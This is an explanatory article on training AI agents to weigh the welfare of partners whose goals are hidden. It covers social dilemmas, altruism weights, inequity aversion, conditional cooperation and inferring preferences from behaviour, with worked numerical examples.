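# Training AI Agents to Care About Others Whose Goals They Cannot See

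## What does it mean for an agent to care about someone whose goals are hidden?

In artificial intelligence research, prosocial concern is an agent's disposition to value another agent's welfare for its own sake, and not only as a means to its own reward. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a video game program, a kitchen robot, or a language model that books flights. If a designer knows what the other agent wants, they can add a term for its welfare to the first agent's objective. Usually this information is not available. People's goals are private, and rival firms do not disclose their software's objectives, so an agent trying to help either must guess, ask, or find a way to be useful without knowing.

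The question comes partly from cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, taking each party's basic preferences as given. It also comes from the search for AI that values human welfare, which is part of alignment research, the attempt to give machines the preferences people intend them to have.

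### Rewards, utilities and games with several learners

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less because the designer multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

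Utility is a broader term than reward. It is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A person has utilities in this sense but no reward signal that an engineer could read. Welfare is how well things go for an agent, and most experiments measure it by total reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), for instance, defines social welfare as the mean reward per agent over one run of the game. Measuring welfare this way does little harm when the agents are game-playing programs, but applying it to people assumes that what they want is good for them, which is sometimes false.

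When several agents learn in one environment, they are playing a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all their actions and each agent receives its own reward. In a common training method, each agent treats the others as part of the environment and pursues its own reward. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) calls this reactive training. If the agents settle on fixed strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

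How much better the agents can do depends on how far their interests coincide. Their interests can coincide fully or conflict fully, but most situations involve some of both. Dafoe and colleagues count 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, when games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have some interest in common.

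### A social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is the agent's reward and the second is its partner's. A partner is any other agent, human or artificial, whose welfare the agent can affect.

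| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. Two selfish agents therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Suppose the agent adds its partner's payoff, multiplied by an altruism weight λ, to its own. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and a negative λ makes it hostile. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation is worth 3 + 3λ and defection is worth 4. Against a defecting partner, cooperation is worth 4λ and defection is worth 1 + λ. In both cases cooperation is worth more once λ exceeds 1/3, so the agent can value its partner's payoff much less than its own and still cooperate.

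It does matter whose welfare an agent gives weight to. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service to humanity. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower number sets the quality of the service. Each agent's utility is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower number (2 each for a tie). If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10 and leaves its partner with 6. The partner then has reason to drop to 5, and the only equilibrium is a quality of zero. With a finer scale of qualities, the bonus could be arbitrarily small relative to the rest of the utility and the result would be the same. Humanity gets nothing even though both agents put most of their weight on what it wants, because they have no regard for each other. When an agent undercuts a tie by one, it gains 1 and the other loses 3, so again a λ just above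 1/3 between the agents would remove the temptation to undercut.

### Cooperation that merely pays

A selfish agent may also cooperate if the game repeats. Suppose its partner plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. Cooperating earns the agent 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 4 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation earns more when γ exceeds 1/3.

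So one agent cooperates because its λ is above 1/3, and another because its γ is. Both make the same moves against this partner. Reinforcement learning scores actions by the reward that follows, so two policies that act alike in every training situation earn the same score. The agents act differently only when cooperating is no longer in their own interest, such as in a final round that both sides know to be final, or with a partner too weak to retaliate. Conitzer and Oesterheld regard repetition as a brittle basis for cooperation even among agents who do meet again. They cite a model in which players on a social network hear about one another's defections. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from everyone to no one.

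Other methods can also produce cooperation without concern for others. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let agents give away part of their reward and found that this moved them towards better equilibria while they remained selfish. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), the agents train only on rewards from the dilemma itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built reciprocating agents that start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and return to cooperating when they can.

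The vocabulary makes this harder to keep straight. Wang and colleagues define prosocial behaviour as behaviour that raises the sum of everyone's rewards, whatever produced it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* says that "altruism" in this field means caring about others' wellbeing, not necessarily at one's own expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on these problems, ties the word to cost. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, it asks how likely an agent is to benefit others "at a material cost to itself".

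Caring about a partner can also raise an agent's own score, which makes concern harder to tell apart from self-interest. In a Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, get a modest but safe reward by foraging, and do badly by hunting alone. Selfish learners tend to end up foraging, because a little doubt about the partner makes hunting look risky, and each refusal to hunt increases the other's doubt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making even one player give some weight to its partner's reward widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. A developer who cares only about its own agent's score therefore has a reason to make that agent prosocial. The agent's concern may be real, but the developer has a reason to keep it only while it improves the agent's score.

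A developer may also have reason to avoid it. An agent with λ above 1/3 in the table keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, and gets 0 while the partner gets 4. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason, and describes it as unlikely that anyone would deploy an altruist that others can exploit. This puts some pressure on real systems to cooperate conditionally and protect themselves, which is the kind of cooperation that is hardest to distinguish from self-interest.

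Cooperation in a test game does not establish that an agent cares about the other player. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists several reasons why a language model might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without any relevant motive: it has seen the game in its training text, it responds to the wording, it recognises a test, or it is not competent enough at pursuing goals to defect. The same page distinguishes an agent that complies with a norm to avoid the penalty from one that complies without such calculation. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour persists.

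### Two parts, and two ways to fail

When the partner's utility is hidden, the agent cannot add the partner's reward to its own. It can only add an estimate:

utility the agent acts on = own reward + λ × (estimate of the partner's reward)

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) name the two parts using terms from psychology. Cognitive empathy, which is working out how someone else is doing, supplies the estimate. Motivational empathy, which is the drive to do something about it, supplies λ. They observe that earlier methods modelled only motivational empathy, because those methods gave each agent the others' true rewards.

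Notation for λ varies between papers. Peysakhovich and Lerer multiply the agent's own reward by 1 − α and the partner's by α, which is equivalent to λ = α/(1 − α), so their "fully prosocial" agent at α = 0.5 has λ = 1. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use λ itself, on a scale where −1 means that the agent values harm to others as much as its own welfare, and they divide the weight evenly when there are several partners. In some experiments the researcher sets λ, but in a language model λ is only a summary of how the system behaves, because nobody can look up its value.

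Either the weight λ or the estimate of what the partner wants can fail out of distribution, when the agent meets partners or situations unlike those in its training. An agent that learned to help partners who could reciprocate may act as though λ were zero towards one who cannot. Or the agent may still give its partner weight but misjudge the partner's goals, and then work hard to provide something the partner does not want. The two failures may look much the same from outside, since the partner ends up worse off in both, but they need different fixes.

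### An example: fetching an object

A helper can fetch an object for its partner. Fetching costs the helper 1. The partner gains 4 if it wants the object and loses 2 if it does not (the object is in the way, perhaps, and has to go back). Let p be the helper's belief, as a probability, that the partner wants it. The partner's expected gain is then 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and the helper acts when

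λ(6p − 2) > 1.

A helper with more concern for the other agent (a higher λ) acts on weaker evidence. It moves only when p is above 2/3 at λ = 0.5, above 1/2 at λ = 1, and above 3/8 at λ = 4.

Suppose the partner does not want the object, but the helper puts the probability that it does at p = 0.6. The helper with λ = 0.5 stays where it is. The helpers with λ = 1 and λ = 4 both fetch the object, and the partner loses 2. At p = 0.4, only the most concerned helper, with λ = 4, fetches it and causes this loss. Now suppose that over many encounters the helper's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two cases. In the first, the helper's beliefs are accurate, so 60% of the partners it rates at 0.6 want the object. In the second, no partner wants it.

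| λ | Acts when p exceeds | Partner's average change, accurate beliefs | Partner's average change, nobody wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | +1.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | +1.25 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 3/8 | +1.33 | −1.25 |

Greater concern amplifies the effect of the helper's belief, whether that belief is right or wrong. Even when beliefs are accurate, extra concern soon stops helping much, because fetching isn't worthwhile below p = 1/3 however large λ is, and the partner's average gain can never pass 1.33. The partner's average gain minus the points the helper gives up is highest at λ = 1. At λ = 4, the helper sometimes gives up 1 point to give its partner an expected quarter of a point. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of something similar in more complicated games, where an agent that gives nearly all its weight to its partner may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful overall.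 Knowing what the partner wants helps far more here than extra concern. If the helper could find out who wants the object, then even at λ = 0.5 it would fetch for exactly those partners, who are half of all partners on average, and raise the partner's average gain to 2.

How much a wrong estimate matters depends on the kind of error. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that judge how others are doing by what they themselves would have earned in the other's place, then tested them in a group of five where two agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Despite the wrong estimates, the group's total reward stayed close to that of agents who saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent did better. The errors probably did little harm because an apple was still good for everybody, so the agents misjudged only the size of the benefit, whereas in the fetching example the error is in the direction.

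Villin and Dimitrakakis produced that more serious failure in a simulated kitchen. They used several methods to infer what mildly antisocial chefs wanted, based on records of their work, and then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ they could adjust. When the partner used the rewards inferred by one existing method, raising λ did not help the remaining chef and in some cases left the chef worse off. Their own method, which used records of the chefs working in different pairs, inferred the rewards more accurately, and raising λ with those estimates did improve the remaining chef's welfare.

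## How are agents trained to give weight to others' welfare?

The most direct method is to train the agent to maximise its own reward plus the other agent's reward multiplied by a weight, λ. The agent doesn't need to estimate what its partner wants, because the researcher wrote the game and the training program can read the partner's true reward at every step. Researchers have tried several formulas for combining the rewards, and agents trained with different formulas behave quite differently, both with each other and with selfish partners.

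### Reward sharing in the Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied reward sharing in the Stag Hunt, where the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the rewards are as follows, with hares as the safe option and the agent's own reward first in each cell:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

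Let p be the probability the agent assigns to its partner hunting the stag. A selfish agent expects a payoff of 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so it hunts the stag only when p is above 3/4.

If the agent instead maximises half its own reward plus half its partner's, which is equivalent to λ = 1, hunting the stag together is still worth 4. Hunting it alone is now worth 1.5, because the partner catches a hare. Catching a hare while the partner hunts the stag alone falls from 3 to 1.5, because the partner gets nothing. Hunting the stag is therefore worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and catching a hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so the agent prefers the stag when p is above 3/8. For any λ, the threshold is 3/(4 + 4λ).

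A lower threshold changes where the players end up. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model each player acts on its belief, sees what the other does, and revises the belief to match. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt the stag and grow more confident. If both start below, they settle on hares. If only one starts above, the result depends on who changes its mind first. Suppose each starting belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

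| | Both start on the stag | Both start on hares | Depends on how they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with λ = 1 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with λ = 1 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points from which the pair goes straight to hunting hares. The selfish partner benefits too, because the prosocial agent will try hunting the stag on weaker evidence.

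Their experiments compared selfish agents with prosocial agents (λ = 1). In the two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In the five-player game, a prosocial agent greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt if the other four each played only with it, but had little influence if everyone played with everyone. In a "weak-link" game, where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, five players still coordinated badly when all were prosocial.

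Peysakhovich and Lerer also built games in which agents move around a 5 × 5 grid. In one, a plant is worth 1 point, a stag caught together is worth 5 to each agent, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses points. A single prosocial agent made little difference, because the stag moves towards the nearest agent, so an agent exploring at random tends to meet it alone and learns to avoid it. In another game, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Here a single prosocial agent helped, because agents playing at random often pick mature plants, and once one agent waits for them the other easily learns to wait as well. So a weight on the partner's reward has an effect only if the agent sometimes takes the helpful action by chance while exploring. The weight can also slow learning when an agent has little influence over its partner's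 reward, because adding that reward to its own then mostly adds noise.

### Envy and guilt

People often care about who is ahead as well as about how much everyone gets. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took an economic model of this attitude and made it into a reward for learning agents. In a group of N agents, agent i maximises

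U_i = r_i − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where r_i is its own reward and the sums run over the other agents j. The weight a penalises the agent for being behind the others, which the researchers compare to envy. The weight b penalises it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

The formula is closer to reward sharing than it looks. For an agent that is ahead of everyone, it simplifies to (1 − b) × own reward + b × the others' average reward. For an agent that is behind everyone, it becomes (1 + a) × own reward − a × the others' average reward, so the altruism weight is negative. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. In a one-round game, those values give the leader a λ of about 0.05 and the agent at the bottom about −0.83. Their games are longer, and the formula compares running totals of each agent's reward,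 in which older rewards count less. One apple then affects the comparison for many steps, which makes the effective weights larger.

They tested this in two five-agent games in which each agent gets 1 point per apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

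Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents cleaned steadily and the group's total reward was large. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could make the group's harvest sustainable by fining the agents that picked too much. The fines wasted much of the group's reward, but the total was still well above what selfish agents earned. A group's success is therefore not reliable evidence that its agents care about each other, because the envious agent gave the others' welfare a negative weight whenever it was behind.

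The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest. Selfish agents struggle to learn that taking an apple now contributes to a shortage much later, and an immediate penalty solves this problem. Some of the apparent effect of a social preference may therefore come from faster feedback.

### Targets for sharing

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use for how people like to divide resources between themselves and others. It expresses a division as an angle:

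θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and maximises

own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where w sets how strongly the target counts. The angle depends only on proportions. It is 45° if everyone gets 1 and also if everyone gets 100, so the second term gives an agent with a 45° target no reason to make the whole group richer. An agent with a 90° target can reduce its penalty by forgoing its own reward, even if nobody else gains from that. The target is therefore a preference about shares, and only indirectly a weight on welfare.

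McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. Every agent had the same target in some populations, while the targets varied around an average in others. The equality score ranges from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
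|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruists (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of altruists earned far more in total than selfish populations, but a few agents received most of the reward. Some agents have to eat the apples even if every agent wants the others to have them, so a minority of the altruists specialised in collecting the reward while most worked for the group.

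The mixed populations avoided much of this inequality, and in Cleanup they also earned the most. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of targets, but their data only partly support this. They trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the lower average target could explain some of the difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues later found that mixed targets produce varied behaviour under other incentive structures too (*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2023).

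### A guilt weight measured from people

Researchers usually choose weights like a, b and w by hand, or try several and keep the best. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure one from human behaviour. They used existing records of 40 people who chose between a sure payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness as they went. They estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate isn't statistically significant and treat it as a starting guess.

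They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task with 20 rounds, in which the agents take turns choosing for both. The choosing agent's reward is its own payoff minus w times its partner's shortfall, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average. The penalty applies only after a risky choice.

| Guilt weight w | Total welfare | Safe choices | Gap between the two agents | Total penalty |
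|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 10% | 2.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 15% | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 40% | 1.78 | 3.11 |
| 1.118 | 18.4 | 46% | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The people in the original study chose the safe option 48% of the time, so the weight of 1.118 came closest to human behaviour. But the agents with no penalty reached the highest total welfare. This may be because the penalty counts the partner's losses but ignores its gains, which discourages lotteries that would be good for the partner on average.

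Another possible reason is that Mehta and Shah define welfare as the summed return, which could mean rewards after penalties are subtracted. The agents at w = 0.5 chose safely in only about one more round out of 20 than the selfish agents, yet their welfare was 2.3 lower, close to the 2.15 they incurred in penalties. With the penalties added back, the four totals become 22.7, 22.5, 23.2 and 21.3, and the selfish agents no longer come first. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences mean little. The weight that best reproduced human caution gave the lowest welfare whether or not the penalties are added back.

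### Selfish partners

An agent that gives others weight unconditionally is easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt solved Cleanup only when most of the group had it. Lerer and Peysakhovich measured the problem in a game called Coins, in which two agents, each with its own colour, collect coins of both colours. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

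Agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to leave each other's coins alone and averaged 68 points each, while selfish agents took every coin and averaged 2. Against a selfish agent, however, a cooperator scored 58 points less than another selfish agent would have. A cooperator's partner earned 41 points more by cheating than by cooperating, so an unconditional cooperator gives its partners a reason to become selfish.

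Lerer and Peysakhovich's reply is conditional cooperation. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, extends the old strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. During training the agent learns a cooperative policy from the summed rewards and a selfish policy from its own reward. During play it begins with the cooperative policy and does the following:

1. It compares each of its partner's actions with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen.
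2. If they differ, it simulates many continuations of the game from each action and estimates how much the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. It then returns to cooperating.

In Coins, two such agents averaged 63 points each. Against a selfish partner, the loss fell from 58 points to 16, and the partner now earned 33 points more by cooperating than by cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish agents from scratch against a fixed partner. These agents learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with the conditional one.

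Judging the partner by its gains mattered. A stricter agent, which defected forever after any unexpected move, averaged 2 points with a copy of itself, no better than pure selfishness. Two cooperative agents can choose slightly different moves harmlessly, but the strict agent treated such differences as betrayal. The threshold makes this mistake less likely, but a higher threshold also lets a partner cheat more without being punished. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes a trade-off between exploitability and the robustness of cooperation. It also points out that the dilemmas in this literature have one obvious way to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich take cooperation to mean maximising the summed reward, which they consider reasonable for symmetric games like theirs. Two agents with different ideas of a fair split could each conclude that the other was cheating.

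Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, later built LASE, a method in which each agent gives part of its reward to the others and gives more to those that seem friendlier. To measure a partner's friendliness, the agent estimates its own future reward given what the partner just did and subtracts the future reward it would have expected from its prediction of the partner's behaviour. It then divides by the difference in estimated reward between the partner's best and worst actions, and treats negative values as zero.

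Suppose there are two agents, and LASE expects a future reward of 10 if its partner cleans and 4 if it doesn't. If LASE thinks the partner has a 25% chance of cleaning, it expects 5.5 on average. If the partner then cleans, LASE gives it (10 − 5.5)/6, or 75%, of its own reward, and if the partner doesn't clean, LASE gives it nothing. Had LASE put the chance of cleaning at 90%, the gift for cleaning would be only 10%. The gift shrinks as LASE becomes more confident that its partner will clean, and falls to zero if LASE is certain. In practice the predictions were imperfect, and LASE gave more to an agent that always cleaned than to one that never did.

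Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three selfish learners and compared it with an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward. The two groups did about equally well. But the agent trained on the group's total did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the LASE agent collected apples and its gifts led one of the selfish learners to clean. Baker (2020) reported in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that reciprocity can also arise without a fixed rule for it, in agents whose social preferences varied at random in training.

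Both replies protect the agent, but they differ sharply in how they treat a partner that can't help. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent punishes only partners that profit from deviating, so it keeps cooperating with one that is clumsy or weak. LASE gives according to how much the partner has benefited LASE, so a partner that can't affect LASE's reward gets nothing, however badly off it is. Because LASE gives only in return for help, its giving falls short of prosocial concern.

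### The partner's true reward

Nearly all these methods use other agents' rewards during training. Kong and colleagues object that reward mixing "depends on direct access to others' reward functions", which may not exist in realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues similarly object to training on the group's total reward because privacy may make it unavailable. But their agents see a running total of every player's reward at each step, so they still need this information after training.

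Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents need their partner's reward only during training, because the finished policy chooses actions from what it sees on the board. But the rewards in the training game determine what it learns about its partner's welfare. In Cleanup, every agent is rewarded for apples, so an agent trained there will clean the river even for a partner that has no use for apples. It can't tell from the board that the cleaning is pointless. Further training could correct this only if someone supplied the new partner's reward.

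Conditional cooperation also relies on an assumption about what the partner wants. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent has to estimate how much its partner gained from each deviation, and it does so using the reward that the partner had in training. If the partner wants something else, the agent could punish harmless behaviour or overlook real cheating.

LASE comes closest to working without the partner's reward, since it measures a partner's friendliness by the effect on LASE's own reward. It can do this because it gives away reward itself, which every learner in these games is built to maximise. Money plays a somewhat similar role among people. Outside the game, an agent usually has to help by providing something more specific, so it needs to know what its partner wants.

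### What the trained agent values

Including others' welfare in an agent's reward doesn't show that the trained agent values their welfare, even with perfect access to others' rewards. Training can produce any disposition that scores well, including a simple habit of walking to the river when it is dirty.

McKee and colleagues' altruists show that reward can be only loosely connected to behaviour. All had the same formula and the same 90° target, but most learned to provide for the group and a few learned to take what the others provided. These specialists kept their roles even when the make-up of the group changed radically. In the mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and left more of the last apples in a patch. The reward therefore moved behaviour in the intended direction, but the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets.

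Training agents on everyone's welfare can produce behaviour that is bad for everyone. Kong and colleagues trained agents on the group's total reward in a hunting game where a successful hunter leaves the board and misses the rewards from later hunts. They suggest that these agents delayed hunting until the last few steps, when it was often too late to find a partner to hunt the stag.

The strongest evidence of concern in these studies may be a simple giving game that Hughes and colleagues ran. One agent has all the apples and can press a button that sends the ones it hasn't eaten to the other agent. A selfish agent has no reason to press it. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones. Pressing it could only reduce their own apples, so they weren't giving in order to get more later. But giving also reduced the guilt penalty, so training rewarded it,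 and an agent that had learned only to press the button would behave the same way.

A more telling test would distinguish a habit of cleaning from concern for the others' welfare. The experimenter could change Cleanup so that the orchard no longer depends on the river, and give the agents another way to make apples grow. An agent that valued the others' welfare and understood the change would switch to the new method, while one that had only learned to clean would keep cleaning. But an agent that kept cleaning might still care about the others and not have noticed that the river no longer matters. The same doubt applies to language models trained on summed rewards, and to any attempt to infer λ from behaviour alone.

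## How much does behaviour reveal about what someone wants?

The agents in the last section could learn to help because the training program read their partners' rewards directly. An agent that helps a person usually has only a record of what that person did. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain such a record. Economists call a similar idea revealed preference.

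Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning only to make a machine copy an expert. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward needn't be true for this purpose, so long as the copy performs well. But a helper needs to know what its partner's actions were for, because it will do things for the partner that the partner never did alone.

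### Learning from a few choices

People make mistakes, so one odd choice shouldn't rule out a utility function completely. The most common model of imperfect choice in alignment research, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisily rational choice:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

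At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. In a task with many steps, the value of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to infer whether its owner prefers tea or coffee. It considers two utility functions, one in which tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, and one with the numbers swapped, and initially assigns them equal probability. At β = 1, a tea lover picks tea with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%, and a coffee lover picks it 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of "tea lover" by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After one cup of tea, the probability that the owner is a tea lover is 73%. After three, the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%. If the owner instead picks tea twice and coffee once, the coffee cancels one of the teas and the probability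 is 73%.

| β | After one tea | After three teas | After two teas and a coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% | 95% |

The robot learns faster if it assumes a higher β, because it treats each choice as stronger evidence. The assumed β also affects whether the robot helps. In the fetching example, a helper with λ = 0.5 acted only when its belief passed 2/3. With the same threshold, this robot would bring tea after seeing the person choose it once if it assumed β = 1, but would wait for more evidence if it assumed β = 0.5.

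Mistakes also help reveal what someone wants. Someone who never errs shows only which option is best, while someone who picks tea 99% of the time presumably prefers it more strongly than someone who picks it 60% of the time. If the noisy-choice model is correct and the robot sees enough behaviour, it can work out how the person would rank every possible policy, which it couldn't do from perfect behaviour.

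### Same behaviour, different wants

The robot above had only two candidates to compare. Without such a shortlist, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call such a reward partially identifiable, meaning that the data can narrow it to a set of functions but no further.

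A standard way to build such a set is potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a person in the hall of a house can sit on the sofa for a reward of 6, or walk through the kitchen to the garden for a reward of 10. The episode ends at the sofa or the garden. With γ = 0.9, the garden is worth 9 from the hall because it is one step further away than the sofa, so the garden is still the better choice. Now suppose the kitchen has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0.

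| Move | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to sofa | 6 | 6 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Kitchen to garden | 10 | 0 |
| Garden route, discounted total | 9 | 9 |

Under the reshaped reward, the person gets the whole gain on entering the kitchen and none from reaching the garden. But the person now loses 1 for each step they stay in the kitchen and 10 for going back to the hall, so the best plan is still to walk on to the garden. Someone whose choices are noisy would also make the same mistakes equally often under either reward. Watching this person in this house, for however long, would therefore not show which reward is the true one.

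The mistake is harmless if the helper plans for the same house and the same γ, because both rewards rank every plan identically. It matters if the person becomes more impatient. At γ = 0.5 the garden is worth only 5 under the original reward, so the person should take the sofa, but the reshaped reward still gives 9 for entering the kitchen. A helper that learned the reshaped reward would lead the person to the kitchen.

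Chance creates another ambiguity. Someone who plays a free game with a one-in-ten chance of winning might value a win at 10, or might value playing at 1 whatever the result. Both average 1 per game, so they lead to the same choices. If the chance of winning rises to one in two, a game is worth 5 to the first kind of player and still 1 to the second. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that none of the standard models of choice can guarantee that a reward inferred from behaviour stays correct when the discount factor or the workings of the environment change.

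### Wants and mistakes

All this assumes that the person is trying, however imperfectly, to get what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour π, and a pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

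Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is short: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. An observer who can predict every action perfectly still hasn't ruled out a single reward function. Suppose the robot's owner always makes tea. Each of these explanations fits:

- She wants tea, and picks what she wants.
- She wants coffee, and picks whatever she wants least.
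- She wants nothing in particular, and makes tea by a fixed rule.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.

Most people would reject all but the first as contrived, and a natural way to put that into a machine is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

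1. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a few lines of code, so a program for any pair that fits is nearly a program for the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The fixed-rule explanation is the behaviour plus a few lines telling the planner to ignore the reward. It is about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs. Wanting tea and choosing well is therefore about as simple as wanting coffee and choosing badly.
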